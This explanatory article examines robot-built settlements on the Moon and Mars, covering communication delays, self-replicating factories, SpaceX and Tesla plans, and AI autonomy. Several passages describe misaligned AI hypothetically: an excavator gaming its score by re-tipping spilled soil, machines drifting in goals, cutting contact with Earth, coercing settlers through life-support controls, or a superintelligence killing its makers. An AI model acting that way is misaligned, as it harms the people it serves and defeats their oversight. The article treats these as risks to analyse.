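# Space colonisation with autonomous robots, and the risks of a machine civilisation independent of Earth

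## What is a robot-built settlement, and what would make it independent of Earth?

A robot-built settlement is a base on another world that machines construct before people arrive, or instead of them. Most current proposals concern the Moon or Mars. Robots would land and set up solar panels or a small nuclear reactor for power. Excavators would dig soil and ice, and processing plants would turn them into oxygen, water, rocket fuel, metal and building material. Engineers call this use of local resources in situ resource utilisation. Other machines would level landing pads, lay roads and put up shelters. In more ambitious proposals, the robots would also make their own spare parts, then more robots, then the factories that make robots.

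NASA, the US space agency, already plans a modest version of a robot-built settlement, a base near the Moon's south pole. Baird (2026), in *Moon Base*, describes a series of crewed and uncrewed missions to build its infrastructure. Сега's *НАСА ще прати роботи, дронове и роувъри на Луната*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that relays the BBC, puts the cost at $20 billion. According to the report, a first, robotic phase of 25 launches should land four tonnes of cargo by 2029. Nuclear and solar power plants come next, then "semi-permanent" housing by 2032, a timetable that many experts think unrealistic. Construction has not begun. Elonce's *Robots antes que astronautas* points out that the landers now in preparation will test which systems can survive lunar conditions. The rocket company SpaceX also plans to land robots on Mars before people.

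*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a more ambitious design, which a NASA summer study team developed in 1980, before any of these programmes began. It starts with a seed factory, the first equipment sent from Earth, from which a larger industry is meant to grow. The seed would weigh 100 tons, about 25 times as much as all the cargo in NASA's present robotic phase. Using only lunar materials, it would expand until it could build a duplicate of itself, and the duplicate could do the same.

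A self-replicating system is a set of machines that can build a working copy of itself. How close a real factory comes to this depends on its closure, which is the share of its own mass that it can make on site. It must import the rest, such as computer chips. A settlement becomes independent of Earth when it can survive, repair itself and grow without further shipments. If AI systems ran such a settlement and made its decisions, it would amount to a machine civilisation.

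### Autonomy, independence and misalignment

Discussions of robot settlements often confuse three properties, though a machine can have any one of them without the other two. Autonomy is the ability to work without instructions from people. Independence is the ability to carry on without supplies from Earth. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended.

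NASA's Mars rovers have some autonomy but nothing else on the list. For two weeks in November 2023, the agency sent them no commands, and NASA reported that Perseverance and Curiosity would stay parked but keep monitoring the weather, the radiation and changes in the surface. Their autonomy was limited, since engineers had prepared their task lists months ahead. The European Space Agency's *Adventures in time and space* describes the same practice in routine operations, where controllers send up chains of commands that keep a spacecraft busy for days or even weeks. A rover cannot make itself a new wheel, so it stops working when enough of its parts wear out.

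The lunar factory design of 1982 shows how a settlement could be independent without being autonomous. Freitas and Gilbreath's team wanted the factory to be reprogrammable by remote control, so that people on Earth could improve, enlarge or reorganise each new generation. If it reached full closure but its machines still waited for a controller's order before each job, it would need nothing from Earth except radio messages. It would stand idle whenever the messages stopped, so its controllers would have a good deal of power over it.

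A robot can be misaligned while still depending on people for orders and parts. For example, a lunar excavator might need operators on Earth to start it every morning and a new drill head from Earth every year. If its makers trained it with a score for each tonne of soil tipped into a hopper, it might learn to scoop up the spillage beside the hopper and tip the same soil in again and again. It would be pursuing something that nobody wanted, but the fault would be a nuisance that the operators could end by switching the machine off.

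People worry about the combination of autonomy, independence from Earth and misalignment. An autonomous, independent settlement could be a great success if its machines' goals match those of their makers, and a misaligned machine that depends on imported parts has an obvious weakness. Knowing only that a robot is autonomous is therefore little help in judging whether people could lose control of it.

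### Delay, launch windows and blackouts

Engineers want the first two properties because of distance. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *Distances between Earth and the International Space Station, the Moon and Mars*, the Moon is 384,400 kilometres away and Mars is between 55.7 and 401.3 million kilometres away, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. No signal travels faster than light, at about 299,792 kilometres per second, so a signal takes at least 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3.1 and 22.3 minutes to reach Mars, with the same delay for a reply. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, also gives a maximum of about 22 minutes each way. Some space agency documents give 24 or 25 minutes, more than these distances account for.

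A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way message. When the rover Curiosity was about to land on Mars in 2012, ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* stated that news of each event would reach Earth more than 13 minutes after it happened. A controller who saw a fault and replied at once would have been responding to a situation more than 13 minutes old, and the reply would have taken about another 13 minutes to arrive.

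In practice the wait is often longer than the light delay. Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Why Moon and Mars?*, expect lunar astronauts to face total lags of up to 14 seconds once equipment delays are included. At Mars, most data from the rovers has to wait for an orbiter to pass overhead and relay it. Blanchet, Eddy and Eubanks (2026), in *IP in Deep Space*, a working draft for the body that sets internet standards, report that calculated round trips between Earth and the rovers ranged from 30 minutes to 170 hours (about a week) over three months of 2024. More relay satellites would shorten the longer waits, but never below the light delay. An operator on Earth could steer a digger on the Moon, though clumsily, while a digger on Mars would have to manage most of the work itself.

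Supplies take even longer to arrive. A crew reaches the Moon in about three days. Efficient flights to Mars have to wait for the planets to line up, which happens about every 26 months, and Glaze and colleagues conclude that resupply could be as rare as once every two years or so. McBrayer and colleagues estimate that the trip itself usually takes 6 to 12 months, and occasionally as little as four. So if a part fails on Mars just after a launch window closes and there is no spare, the replacement could take around three years to arrive. This delay is a strong reason to make parts on Mars.

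Long communication delays give designers a reason to make robots autonomous, and rare supply ships give them a reason to make the settlement independent, whether or not anybody has thought about a machine civilisation. Designers have no comparable reason to make the robots misaligned, so misalignment would have to arise by accident.

Communication with Mars is also disrupted about every 26 months, when the Sun lies between the two planets, an alignment called solar conjunction. Hot, ionised gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere can corrupt radio signals that pass close by, and a garbled command might make a spacecraft do something its controllers never intended. The two weeks without commands in November 2023 were a precaution against this. According to *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that manages the Mars relay network, the spacecraft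 could still send health reports for most of that time, and controllers expected to hear nothing for only two days, while Mars was fully behind the Sun's disk.

The length of the blackout depends on the equipment, and the familiar figure of two weeks partly reflects present radios and relays. McBrayer and colleagues calculated how long the line of sight from Earth to Mars would stay too near the Sun during eight conjunctions between 2034 and 2049. If a radio link fails within one degree of the Sun, the average interruption lasts 2.9 days. The average rises to 11.8 days at two degrees, 19.6 days at three degrees, and 66.9 days for a very sensitive link that fails within ten degrees. Higher radio frequencies are generally disrupted less. A relay spacecraft on Earth's own orbit, far ahead of Earth or behind it, could pass signals around the Sun and avoid the gap altogether, but this would add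 about five minutes of delay each way.

Silence can also mean that something has broken. In January 2026, as Mars came out from behind the Sun, NASA (2026) resumed its attempts to reach MAVEN, an orbiter it had lost contact with. The conjunction had prevented communication, but the orbiter was also silent for a separate reason, which remained when the conjunction ended. A settlement's machines could cause a third kind of silence by choosing to cut contact permanently. Observers on Earth can calculate when a conjunction will end, but they might take a while to tell a refusal to answer from a broken transmitter, because in both cases they would receive no signal.

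Space engineers do not plan for machines that refuse commands from Earth. Blanchet and colleagues write that because people control spacecraft from Earth, they should always be able to manage them from there. That rule is sensible for every machine now on the Moon or Mars, but it is a design goal and does not guarantee that people could control a settlement that builds and programs its own machines.

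### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann gave the first serious answer to the question of whether a machine can build a copy of itself. An old objection held that this was impossible because the machine would need a description of itself, and that description, being part of the machine, would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's scheme, as Freitas and Gilbreath recount it, avoids this regress by using one description in two ways. The machine consists of a constructor, which can pick up parts and join them, and a memory tape that holds the description. The constructor first reads the tape as instructions. It searches a surrounding "sea" of spare parts for each piece it needs, throws back the wrong ones, and assembles a second machine whose tape is blank. Then it copies its own tape onto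 the blank one and switches the offspring on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the copying step duplicates it whole. Living cells do much the same when they read their DNA to make proteins and copy it separately for the next cell.

This first version was only a sketch. Von Neumann later moved the problem to an endless checkerboard in which every square is in one of 29 possible states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He could then prove that a pattern of squares can build a copy of itself, including its instructions.

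The proof answers the logical objection but not the practical one. Von Neumann's machine is surrounded by finished parts, while a factory on the Moon would have to start with dust and rock. He also said little about whether such machines could improve from one generation to the next. In his scheme, a constructor follows the instructions on its tape without understanding them. If the tape changes, the offspring changes too, and it passes the altered tape on to its own offspring. In a settlement nobody supervises, this is one way goal drift, a gradual change in what the machines pursue, could begin.

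### The chain of argument

The case for worrying about a robot-built settlement runs through seven steps.

1. Robots build a working settlement on the Moon or Mars.
2. Its industry grows, because part of its output is more machines.
3. Imports end, once the industry can make the last of the parts that used to come from Earth.
4. People on Earth lose their influence, since they have no shipments left to withhold and the machines can ignore their commands.
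5. The aims of the AI systems in charge differ from the aims of people.
6. Those systems cut contact.
7. People come to harm.

Each link can fail separately. Dust might wear out the robots before they finish their work. An industry might never make anything more complex than bricks and steel beams, or it might grow large but still import chips for decades. People could keep some influence after the last supply ship, for instance through commands that the machines are built to obey. The AI systems might have the goals their makers intended, and if they did not, they might still find it useful to stay in contact with Earth. A settlement that stopped answering could also leave Earth alone, which would be an expensive loss but would not hurt anyone on Earth.

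The full sequence can be no more probable than its least probable step, which is a point in the sceptics' favour. However, an industry that needs no imports is harder to influence, so success at the third step makes the fourth more likely. Harm could also occur without the full sequence. Misaligned machines could injure people in a settlement that still took deliveries from Earth and answered every message.

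The links also need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test the first three with excavators, furnaces and parts lists, and some are trying to make those steps succeed. The fifth and sixth depend on how AI systems behave once nobody can correct them, in a place where nobody has yet run such a system.

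## Why send robots to Mars or the Moon before people?

Most supporters of robot-built settlements favour them for practical reasons unrelated to machine civilisations. Robots do not need air, food or a return journey, while a human crew needs a pressurised cabin, food for the whole stay, radiation shielding and a fuelled rocket to get home. All of this adds weight to the cargo, and much of it has to work from the day the crew lands.

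If a robot breaks down on Mars, its owners lose only a machine, but people there would face serious physical hazards, which Klaes (2022) describes in *In Person or Proxy to Mars and Beyond?*. Mars has very thin air and almost no magnetic field, so radiation reaches the ground and settlers would probably have to live under soil or deep underground. Gravity is 38 per cent of Earth's, and nobody knows how that would affect a pregnancy or a growing child. The crew of a space station can be home within hours, while a crew on Mars would be months or years from help.

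Klaes also explains that planners used to assume people had to go because a trained astronaut was far more capable than any computer a rocket could lift. In 1962 the computer aboard Mariner 2, the first probe to explore Venus successfully, could handle 11 real-time commands, with one spare and three stored. That reason for sending people has weakened as computers have improved.

Robots could also prepare a base before people arrive. In 1990 the engineers Robert Zubrin and David Baker proposed sending an unfuelled return ship to Mars ahead of the crew. It would make its own propellant on the surface, and the astronauts would leave Earth only once its tanks were full. If the equipment failed, nobody would be stranded. A base built by robots would extend the same precaution to air, water, power and shelter. Not a Tesla App, a website for Tesla owners, suggests that humanoid robots could assemble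 habitats, process ice and start producing food. This would protect settlers only at the start, because the base's oxygen plant has to keep running for as long as people live there.

### Should robots replace astronauts altogether?

*The End of Astronauts* (2022), by Donald Goldsmith and the astrophysicist and former Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, argues that robots are the future of space exploration. According to Nautilus' *Humans Living on Mars May Not Be Human for Long* (2023), Rees thinks robots can do as much science as astronauts for less money and at much less risk. He still expects a small colony on Mars by 2100, made up mostly of adventurers who pay their own way and accept that they may die. He also expects them to re-engineer their own bodies. He objects to publicly funded astronauts because an agency that spends taxpayers' money has to pay a great deal to keep its crews safe.

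One objection to sending robots first is that people on the spot work much faster. In December 1972 two Apollo 17 astronauts drove about 36 kilometres across the Moon in three days. NASA's Opportunity rover took more than nine years to cover the same distance on Mars. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford used a similar comparison in *Dispelling the Myth of Robotic Efficiency* (2012) to argue that astronauts are worth their cost.

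The comparison is fair to the robots of the time but a poor guide to future ones. Opportunity was small, solar-powered and dependent on instructions from Earth, so some of its slowness came from the light delay and weak software. A rover that could choose its own route and which rocks to study would close part of the gap. Quick judgement about unfamiliar things also matters more in exploration than in building a base, where much of the work is repetitive. A slow robotic digger could work for two years and finish a trench before a crew left Earth.

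The other reply is that robots can collect knowledge for everyone on Earth to share, but if the goal is for people to live on Mars, a settlement without people has failed, however cheap it was. Klaes once held a version of this view. He thought that humanity would stagnate or destroy itself if people did not spread beyond Earth, and he was indignant when scientists said that robots were better explorers. He now thinks that humans in their present form may not be the best settlers in the long run.

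The case for sending robots first is strong whether or not the goal is human settlement, since both sides want machines to do the early work. Sending robots alone, however, makes sense only if one doesn't care much whether people ever follow.

### What have SpaceX and Tesla announced?

Elon Musk has made many of the boldest recent promises. He runs SpaceX and Tesla, a carmaker that is also developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. In February 2026 SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), he predicted that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI computers. He wrote that data centres in orbit would "fund and enable self-growing bases on the Moon, an entire civilization on Mars".

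A few days later Musk put the Moon ahead of Mars. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reprints his post of 8 February announcing that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon". He thought a Moon city might take less than 10 years and a Mars city more than 20, with work on Mars to begin in about five to seven years. His reason was that, by his figures, a ship can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two, but can leave for Mars only every 26 months. SpaceX would therefore have nearly 80 chances to send improved equipment to the Moon for each chance at Mars. This is a good argument for starting with the Moon when the robots have not yet been tried on either world.

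On 11 February Musk told xAI's staff that the Moon city would be for building AI satellites in its factories and launching them into deep space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher. He repeated the plan to investors on 4 August, in SpaceX's first quarterly earnings call. "We're going to build the factories on the moon," he said. "The robots will be helpful with that" (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). The factories would make Starmind satellites, which SpaceX first wants to launch from Earth in a constellation of a million.

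Musk gave investors no details about the robots, though Wall presumes he meant Optimus. He did say the Moon would produce solar panels and radiators, which get rid of a satellite's waste heat. Both are bulky, so not launching them from Earth would be an obvious saving. He did not mention computer chips in that passage. A factory that made these parts but imported the chips would fit his description and still depend on Earth.

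Musk's largest claim is that Optimus "will be the first Von Neumann machine, capable of building civilization by itself", as he wrote in a post quoted by Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet*. Taken literally, this claims too much for a single robot. A humanoid that assembles another from finished parts is doing what von Neumann's constructor did with a supply of ready-made components. To copy itself from Martian rock, it would need mines, smelters, a motor factory and a chip plant, and the robots would also have to be able to copy those. Optimus might one day do the manual work in a self-replicating system, but the system would have to include all of that industry.

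Tesla and SpaceX may soon merge, which would put the robots, the rockets and the AI under one owner. Musk confirmed on 20 October that committees at both companies were discussing a merger, which shareholders would have to approve, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). A merger would not in itself produce a base, however. In October, Infobae traced a popular video of Optimus robots building one on the Moon to a seller of Tesla accessories, which had made it as speculation.

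### How have the target dates held up?

Musk's target dates for reaching Mars have been unreliable. According to Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*, Musk proposed in 2016 to land a Dragon capsule there by 2018, and a year later he suggested landing Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, in 2022. In March 2025, Not a Tesla App reported, he expected a Starship to leave for Mars with Optimus on board by the end of 2026. He has also spoken of sending five uncrewed Starships in 2026.

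The target date for the Moon has also slipped. In February 2026 the target for an uncrewed landing was March 2027, according to *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (Ганиев, 2026), a Russian article relaying the Wall Street Journal. By October, SpaceX's schedule showed the first landing in late 2027 (*SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году*, 2026).

| Stated | Target | Position in mid-November 2026 |
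|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Dragon capsule on Mars by 2018 | Missed |
| 2017 | Starship on Mars in 2022 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Starship and Optimus leave for Mars by late 2026 | Postponed by years |
| March 2025 | People land on Mars in 2029 to 2031 | Work on a Mars city now due to start around 2031 to 2033 |
| February 2026 | Uncrewed Starship on the Moon in March 2027 | Moved to late 2027 |
| February 2026 | Moon city in under 10 years, Mars city in over 20 | Still open |

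In November 2026 Starship was still making test flights. It first reached orbit in September and did so again on its next flight, on 13 November, although WSVN's *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion* reported that the booster fell into the Gulf of Mexico and blew up. Starship has to refuel in orbit before it can go any further, and Cyprus Mail's *SpaceX to attempt first Starship spacecraft recovery on land in 15th flight* (2026) lists fuel transfer among the tests still to come, so no Optimus robot will be on its way to Mars by the end of the year.

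Musk's date for a self-sufficient city on Mars is harder to check because it is so far off. In 2025 he said a self-sustaining settlement was possible within about 30 years. His February 2026 figure of "20+ years" is a minimum, so it is not necessarily sooner. If work begins between 2031 and 2033 and the city is finished in 2046, the earliest date his wording allows, SpaceX would have only six or seven launch windows to build it. SpaceX has already missed several windows, so it is unlikely to make good use of all of these.

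SpaceX also had money at stake in these announcements. The shift to the Moon came shortly before it sold shares to the public, and the August statements were made to investors. This does not show that Musk was insincere, and SpaceX has put at least $15 billion of its own money into Starship. Nor do missed dates show that the plans are impossible, since Starship did reach orbit, years late. Musk's statements are probably best read as good evidence of what his companies want to build, but weak evidence of when they will build it.

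### Would a second planet insure humanity?

Musk's main argument for settling other worlds is that people there could survive a catastrophe on Earth. A second planet helps only against dangers that stay on one planet. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two planets has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole population over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both populations is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If half of each planet's risk comes from one cause that would strike both together, the chance rises to a little over 5 per cent, and protection against local disasters cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

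To serve as insurance against the loss of Earth, the settlement must also be able to survive without supplies from Earth. A town on Mars that imports its chips would outlast Earth only until its spares ran out. But if the settlement needed no shipments, people on Earth could no longer influence it by withholding them. The settlement must also include people, because if robots went instead and Earth was lost, the machines might carry on but they would not have saved anyone.

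Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, applies the insurance argument to AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024). Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and he proposes that AI is the "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all of them from lasting or spreading. Rival groups might turn AI into weapons and start a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligent system might find its makers a nuisance and get rid of them, for instance by releasing a deadly virus.

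Garrett points out that all of this assumes the AI and its makers share one planet. If people lived on several, those on the other planets would survive a disaster on one and could learn from it. He suggests using remote outposts to test advanced AI, because an experiment could go wrong there without immediately threatening everyone. But people on Earth would find it hard to intervene at a remote outpost, so the idea is safe only if the AI cannot leave the outpost by radio or rocket.

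Garrett uses the Drake equation to check whether his theory fits the lack of detected signals from other civilisations. The equation estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are transmitting radio signals. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and then by L, the number of years a civilisation transmits. With optimistic values for the fractions, the equation gives about 0.01 × L civilisations. If AI ends each one after 100 to 200 years of transmitting, only one or two are transmitting at any time, and we would not expect to hear from them.

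This is a weak consistency check. Garrett acknowledges that biologists prefer values for the origin of life and intelligence that are many orders of magnitude smaller. With those values, the galaxy would be silent even if AI were harmless. A takeover by AI also wouldn't explain the silence by itself, since Garrett thinks machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. His theory works only if the machines also perish, or at least stay quiet.

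Garrett concedes a more practical difficulty with the timing. He writes that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining human presence on other planets may take many decades or even centuries. On his own account, settlements would probably come too late to protect humanity from an AI disaster. He therefore also calls for regulation of AI on Earth, although he doubts that it will be easy.

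### Could AI follow people to Mars?

An older objection is that distance may not help. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, reportedly told Elon Musk that his plan to colonise Mars would not work because of AI. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk got warning AI could destroy Mars colony* (2023), which relays a Business Insider report, describes the worry as AI that assists the settlers but ends up destroying the colony. The story is second-hand at best, but the objection is a good one.

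Settlers could take AI to Mars with them, as every current plan assumes they will, or a hostile AI on Earth could attack them there. Any settlement that accepts software updates from Earth could receive harmful code within minutes. An AI that had taken control of Earth would also have Earth's rockets, while the settlement would be a small town in sealed buildings. Mars might be spared if the AI had no interest in it, or if the settlers cut the radio link in time and could live without supplies from Earth. Both are unlikely, so a Mars settlement would be poor insurance against hostile AI.

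Settlers would also depend on their machines more than people on Earth do. If the software that runs a city's power grid fails, the residents may be cold and hungry, but they can still breathe. Klaes notes that the environment of Mars would kill an exposed settler within minutes. An AI system that controlled the oxygen plant, the pressure doors and the reactor could coerce the people inside without weapons, and a software fault could kill them by accident.

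Engineers could reduce this dependence by fitting hand-operated valves, storing several weeks of oxygen and using simple controllers that no AI can reprogram. But these safeguards take up crew time and cargo space, which the robots are meant to save. The problem would be worse in a base built by robots, because machines would have designed it around their own work and would already be able to run it when the first people arrived. Unless the crew trained to take over, the machines would control their living conditions.

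### Which dangers would a second planet guard against?

A self-sufficient settlement would protect humanity against disasters confined to Earth. An asteroid on course for Earth would miss Mars. Dust from a huge volcanic eruption could ruin Earth's harvests without affecting Mars, and a nuclear war might not reach Mars if the settlers took no part in it. Distance would also help against an epidemic, since a six-month flight would serve as quarantine for most diseases. The Moon is only two or three days away, so its distance would offer much less protection, but it would be as safe as Mars from most asteroids.

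For most of these dangers, though, a shelter on Earth would be a cheaper safeguard than a city on Mars, as the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue in *A City on Mars* (2023). Even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, Earth would have breathable air, normal gravity and plenty of water, so it would remain a far better place to live than Mars. A shelter with its own food and power could keep a group of survivors alive through many of the disasters that a Mars city is supposed to guard against. The extra value of a Mars city is protection against catastrophes that no shelter on Earth would survive. A hostile superintelligence might be one, but it is also the danger most likely to reach Mars.

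The Weinersmiths doubt that people are ready to settle space. Nobody has conceived or borne a child there, and astronauts' experience in orbit provides little evidence about growing up in low gravity. Sealed habitats are difficult too. In the early 1990s eight people spent two years inside Biosphere 2, a closed complex of gardens and living quarters in Arizona. They went hungry, and the oxygen fell so low that the operators had to pump in more. The Weinersmiths also fear that a rush for the best sites could cause conflict between states on Earth, which would make a catastrophe more likely. They would rather wait, do the research and work out the law, and then send a large group of settlers at once.

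Sending robots first could address some of these doubts. Machines could run a sealed greenhouse on Mars for years before anyone's life depended on it, and could tend a colony of mice to find out whether mammals can breed there. Using robots might also overcome another of the Weinersmiths' objections, that a settlement would need an enormous population to have all the skills required to survive without Earth. A few thousand people might be enough if robots did most of the work, though they would be independent of Earth only as long as the robots kept working for them.

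## What can robots do on other worlds today?

Robots on Mars have driven, flown, drilled into rock and, in one small experiment, made oxygen. No robot on Mars or the Moon has built a shelter, repaired another robot or made a spare part. The humanoid robots that SpaceX wants to send are still in early production.

### Driving on Mars

The rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, plans most of its own driving. It photographs the ground ahead as it drives, and its navigation software maps the rocks and slopes and compares possible paths. Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, reported that the software had assessed 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year (about 23 Earth months). The older rover Opportunity drove only 2.4 kilometres this way in 14 years.

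People still decide where Perseverance goes. They mark the route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover finds its way from one to the next. In December 2025 JPL's engineers gave this job to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model studied photographs taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints. R&D World adds that it wrote the waypoints in the same command language that human drivers use. The engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The second drive took two and a half hours, at just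 under 100 metres an hour.

The model ran on Earth and did planning work that people normally do there, so the drives made the rover no less dependent on its controllers. The drives also relied on the rover's older software, and JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths that the rover compared along the way. Two drives are too few to show how often such plans would strand a rover, and one bad plan could be enough to lose it. Spirit, an earlier rover, sank into soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

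Driving is also easier than building in that a rover barely changes the ground it crosses, while a robot that digs a trench or stacks blocks changes its own worksite and has to deal with the results.

### Making oxygen from Martian air

Perseverance also carried MOXIE, an instrument about the size of a lunchbox and the first to make oxygen on another planet. It compressed Martian air, which is mostly carbon dioxide, heated it to about 800 degrees Celsius and used an electric current to split off oxygen.

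Between April 2021 and August 2023, MOXIE ran 16 times and made 122 grams of oxygen, which JPL compares to what a small dog breathes in 10 hours. The oxygen was at least 98 per cent pure, and the best rate was 12 grams an hour, twice the target of six. MIT AeroAstro, reporting on the first seven runs, said MOXIE met its target by day and by night and in different seasons. This was a useful test because the density of Martian air varies with the time of day and the season, and thinner air contains less carbon dioxide from which to make oxygen.

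The runs were short, however. In August 2022 MOXIE made oxygen for 70 minutes but held its peak rate for only one minute because, according to NASA, the rover could not spare the power for more. At 6 to 12 grams an hour, its total output represents roughly 10 to 20 hours of production over more than two years, which is far too little to show whether the equipment would last.

A crew would need a much larger oxygen plant than MOXIE. According to MOXIE's team, about 21 grams an hour could keep one person alive. Four people would need about 84 grams an hour, seven times MOXIE's best rate of 12 grams. The rocket home would need far more, because its engines burn fuel with oxygen. NASA estimated in 2021 that launching four astronauts from Mars would take about 25 tonnes of oxygen. To make that in the 26 months between launch windows, a plant would have to produce 1.3 kilograms an hour without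 stopping, about 110 times MOXIE's best rate. It would also have to keep out dust, and liquefy and store the oxygen.

MOXIE showed that oxygen can be made from the air on Mars. It is weaker evidence that the rest of a settlement's industry would work, because air is the easiest raw material to collect there, whereas ice and metal ore have to be dug up first.

### Can humanoid robots do the manual work?

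Tesla started making Optimus on a production line in Fremont, California, in the autumn of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the company calls them its first "production-quality bots". The finished line is designed to make a million robots a year, but Tesla Mag's *Optimus* and the investor article *Tesla Aktie* both point out that Tesla has not published how many it has built.

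The hands are the hardest part because each one needs many small motors and sensors in a tight space and has to survive constant knocks. Musk told investors in October that Tesla was fitting its Optimus robots with hands that were not the final design (Parolari, *Elon Musk quiere fabricar un millón de robots Optimus al año*, 2026). He also said that the robot could not be allowed to wear out after a month, and that much AI work remained before it would be useful in open-ended tasks (La Opinión, *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?*, 2026). The month was part of a requirement, not a measured lifetime, but if a pair of hands did last only that long, each robot on Mars would need 26 pairs between launch windows.

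At Tesla's annual meeting in December, Musk said the company's robots still needed to run for long periods without close technical supervision and to have hands that could repeat delicate tasks. He called mass production much harder than building prototypes (Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026)). He expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale in about a year.

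Tesla also lacks training data for its robots. Its cars send back recordings from millions of journeys, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise a wide range of tasks and feed the results into the next version of the software. The robots would practise in Earth's gravity and clean air, so the data would not cover conditions on other worlds.

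Most reporting on Optimus relays what Tesla and Musk have said, so independent evidence of what it can do is scarce. Musk's admissions are fairly credible because they count against his own product. Public demonstrations are less helpful because a remote-controlled robot can look just like an autonomous one on video. When an Optimus fell over backwards at an event in Miami in December 2025, its hand movements started an argument about whether a person was controlling it remotely. The difference matters on Mars, where an operator's correction would arrive at least six minutes after the robot's mistake.

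Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, is further along than the company's Optimus robot, but Infobae reports that remote operators currently move the cars that get stuck. An Optimus stuck on Mars would have to free itself or wait for another robot.

### Has Starship shown that it can deliver them?

One of Starship's engines shut down early on its first orbital flight, on 28 September 2026. The ship still released its satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short by several hours, according to WAM's *SpaceX’s latest Starship engine failure could affect Nasa’s Moon mission programme* (2026). On the November flight, the ship circled Earth 14 times in about 22 hours, released 26 satellites, and flew back to Texas, where two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it (KIOS's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship and makes history* (2026)).

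SpaceX had never recovered a ship from orbit before this catch, and doing so regularly should make flights cheaper. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*, one catch does not show that the company can routinely inspect, refurbish and relaunch ships. The catch also has little bearing on landing on the Moon or Mars, where there is no tower and a ship would have to come down on legs on unprepared ground.

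The biggest gap is refuelling in orbit, which tankers would have to do before each trip to the Moon or Mars. The propellants are extremely cold liquids that tend to boil away, and SpaceX has not yet pumped them from one ship to another in space. In March 2024 it moved about 10 tonnes of liquid oxygen between two tanks inside a single ship (The Standard Dispatch and Mail, *Starship's Thirteenth Flight Test*), which tested the pumping but not the docking. Fuelling tests are expected within the next several flights, according to CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket*.

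Nobody knows how many tanker flights each trip will take. A member of NASA's safety panel put the latest estimate for one crewed Moon landing at around 22, while Musk predicts six to eight. Even with Musk's figure, delivering robots would depend on several launches and propellant transfers going well.

### How long can an AI system work alone?

A base on Mars has to keep operating through a communications blackout of about two weeks, and its machines may wait 26 months for spare parts. People sometimes judge whether AI is ready for this by its "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. This figure does not measure how long the model could be left alone.

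METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then records which tasks a model completes, and fits a curve for the chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the expert needs, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. A horizon of 16 hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take an expert 16 hours. The model itself may finish in 20 minutes or run for two days.

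A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for running an oxygen plant. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 10 minutes. These figures depend on the shape of the curve, which is disputed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

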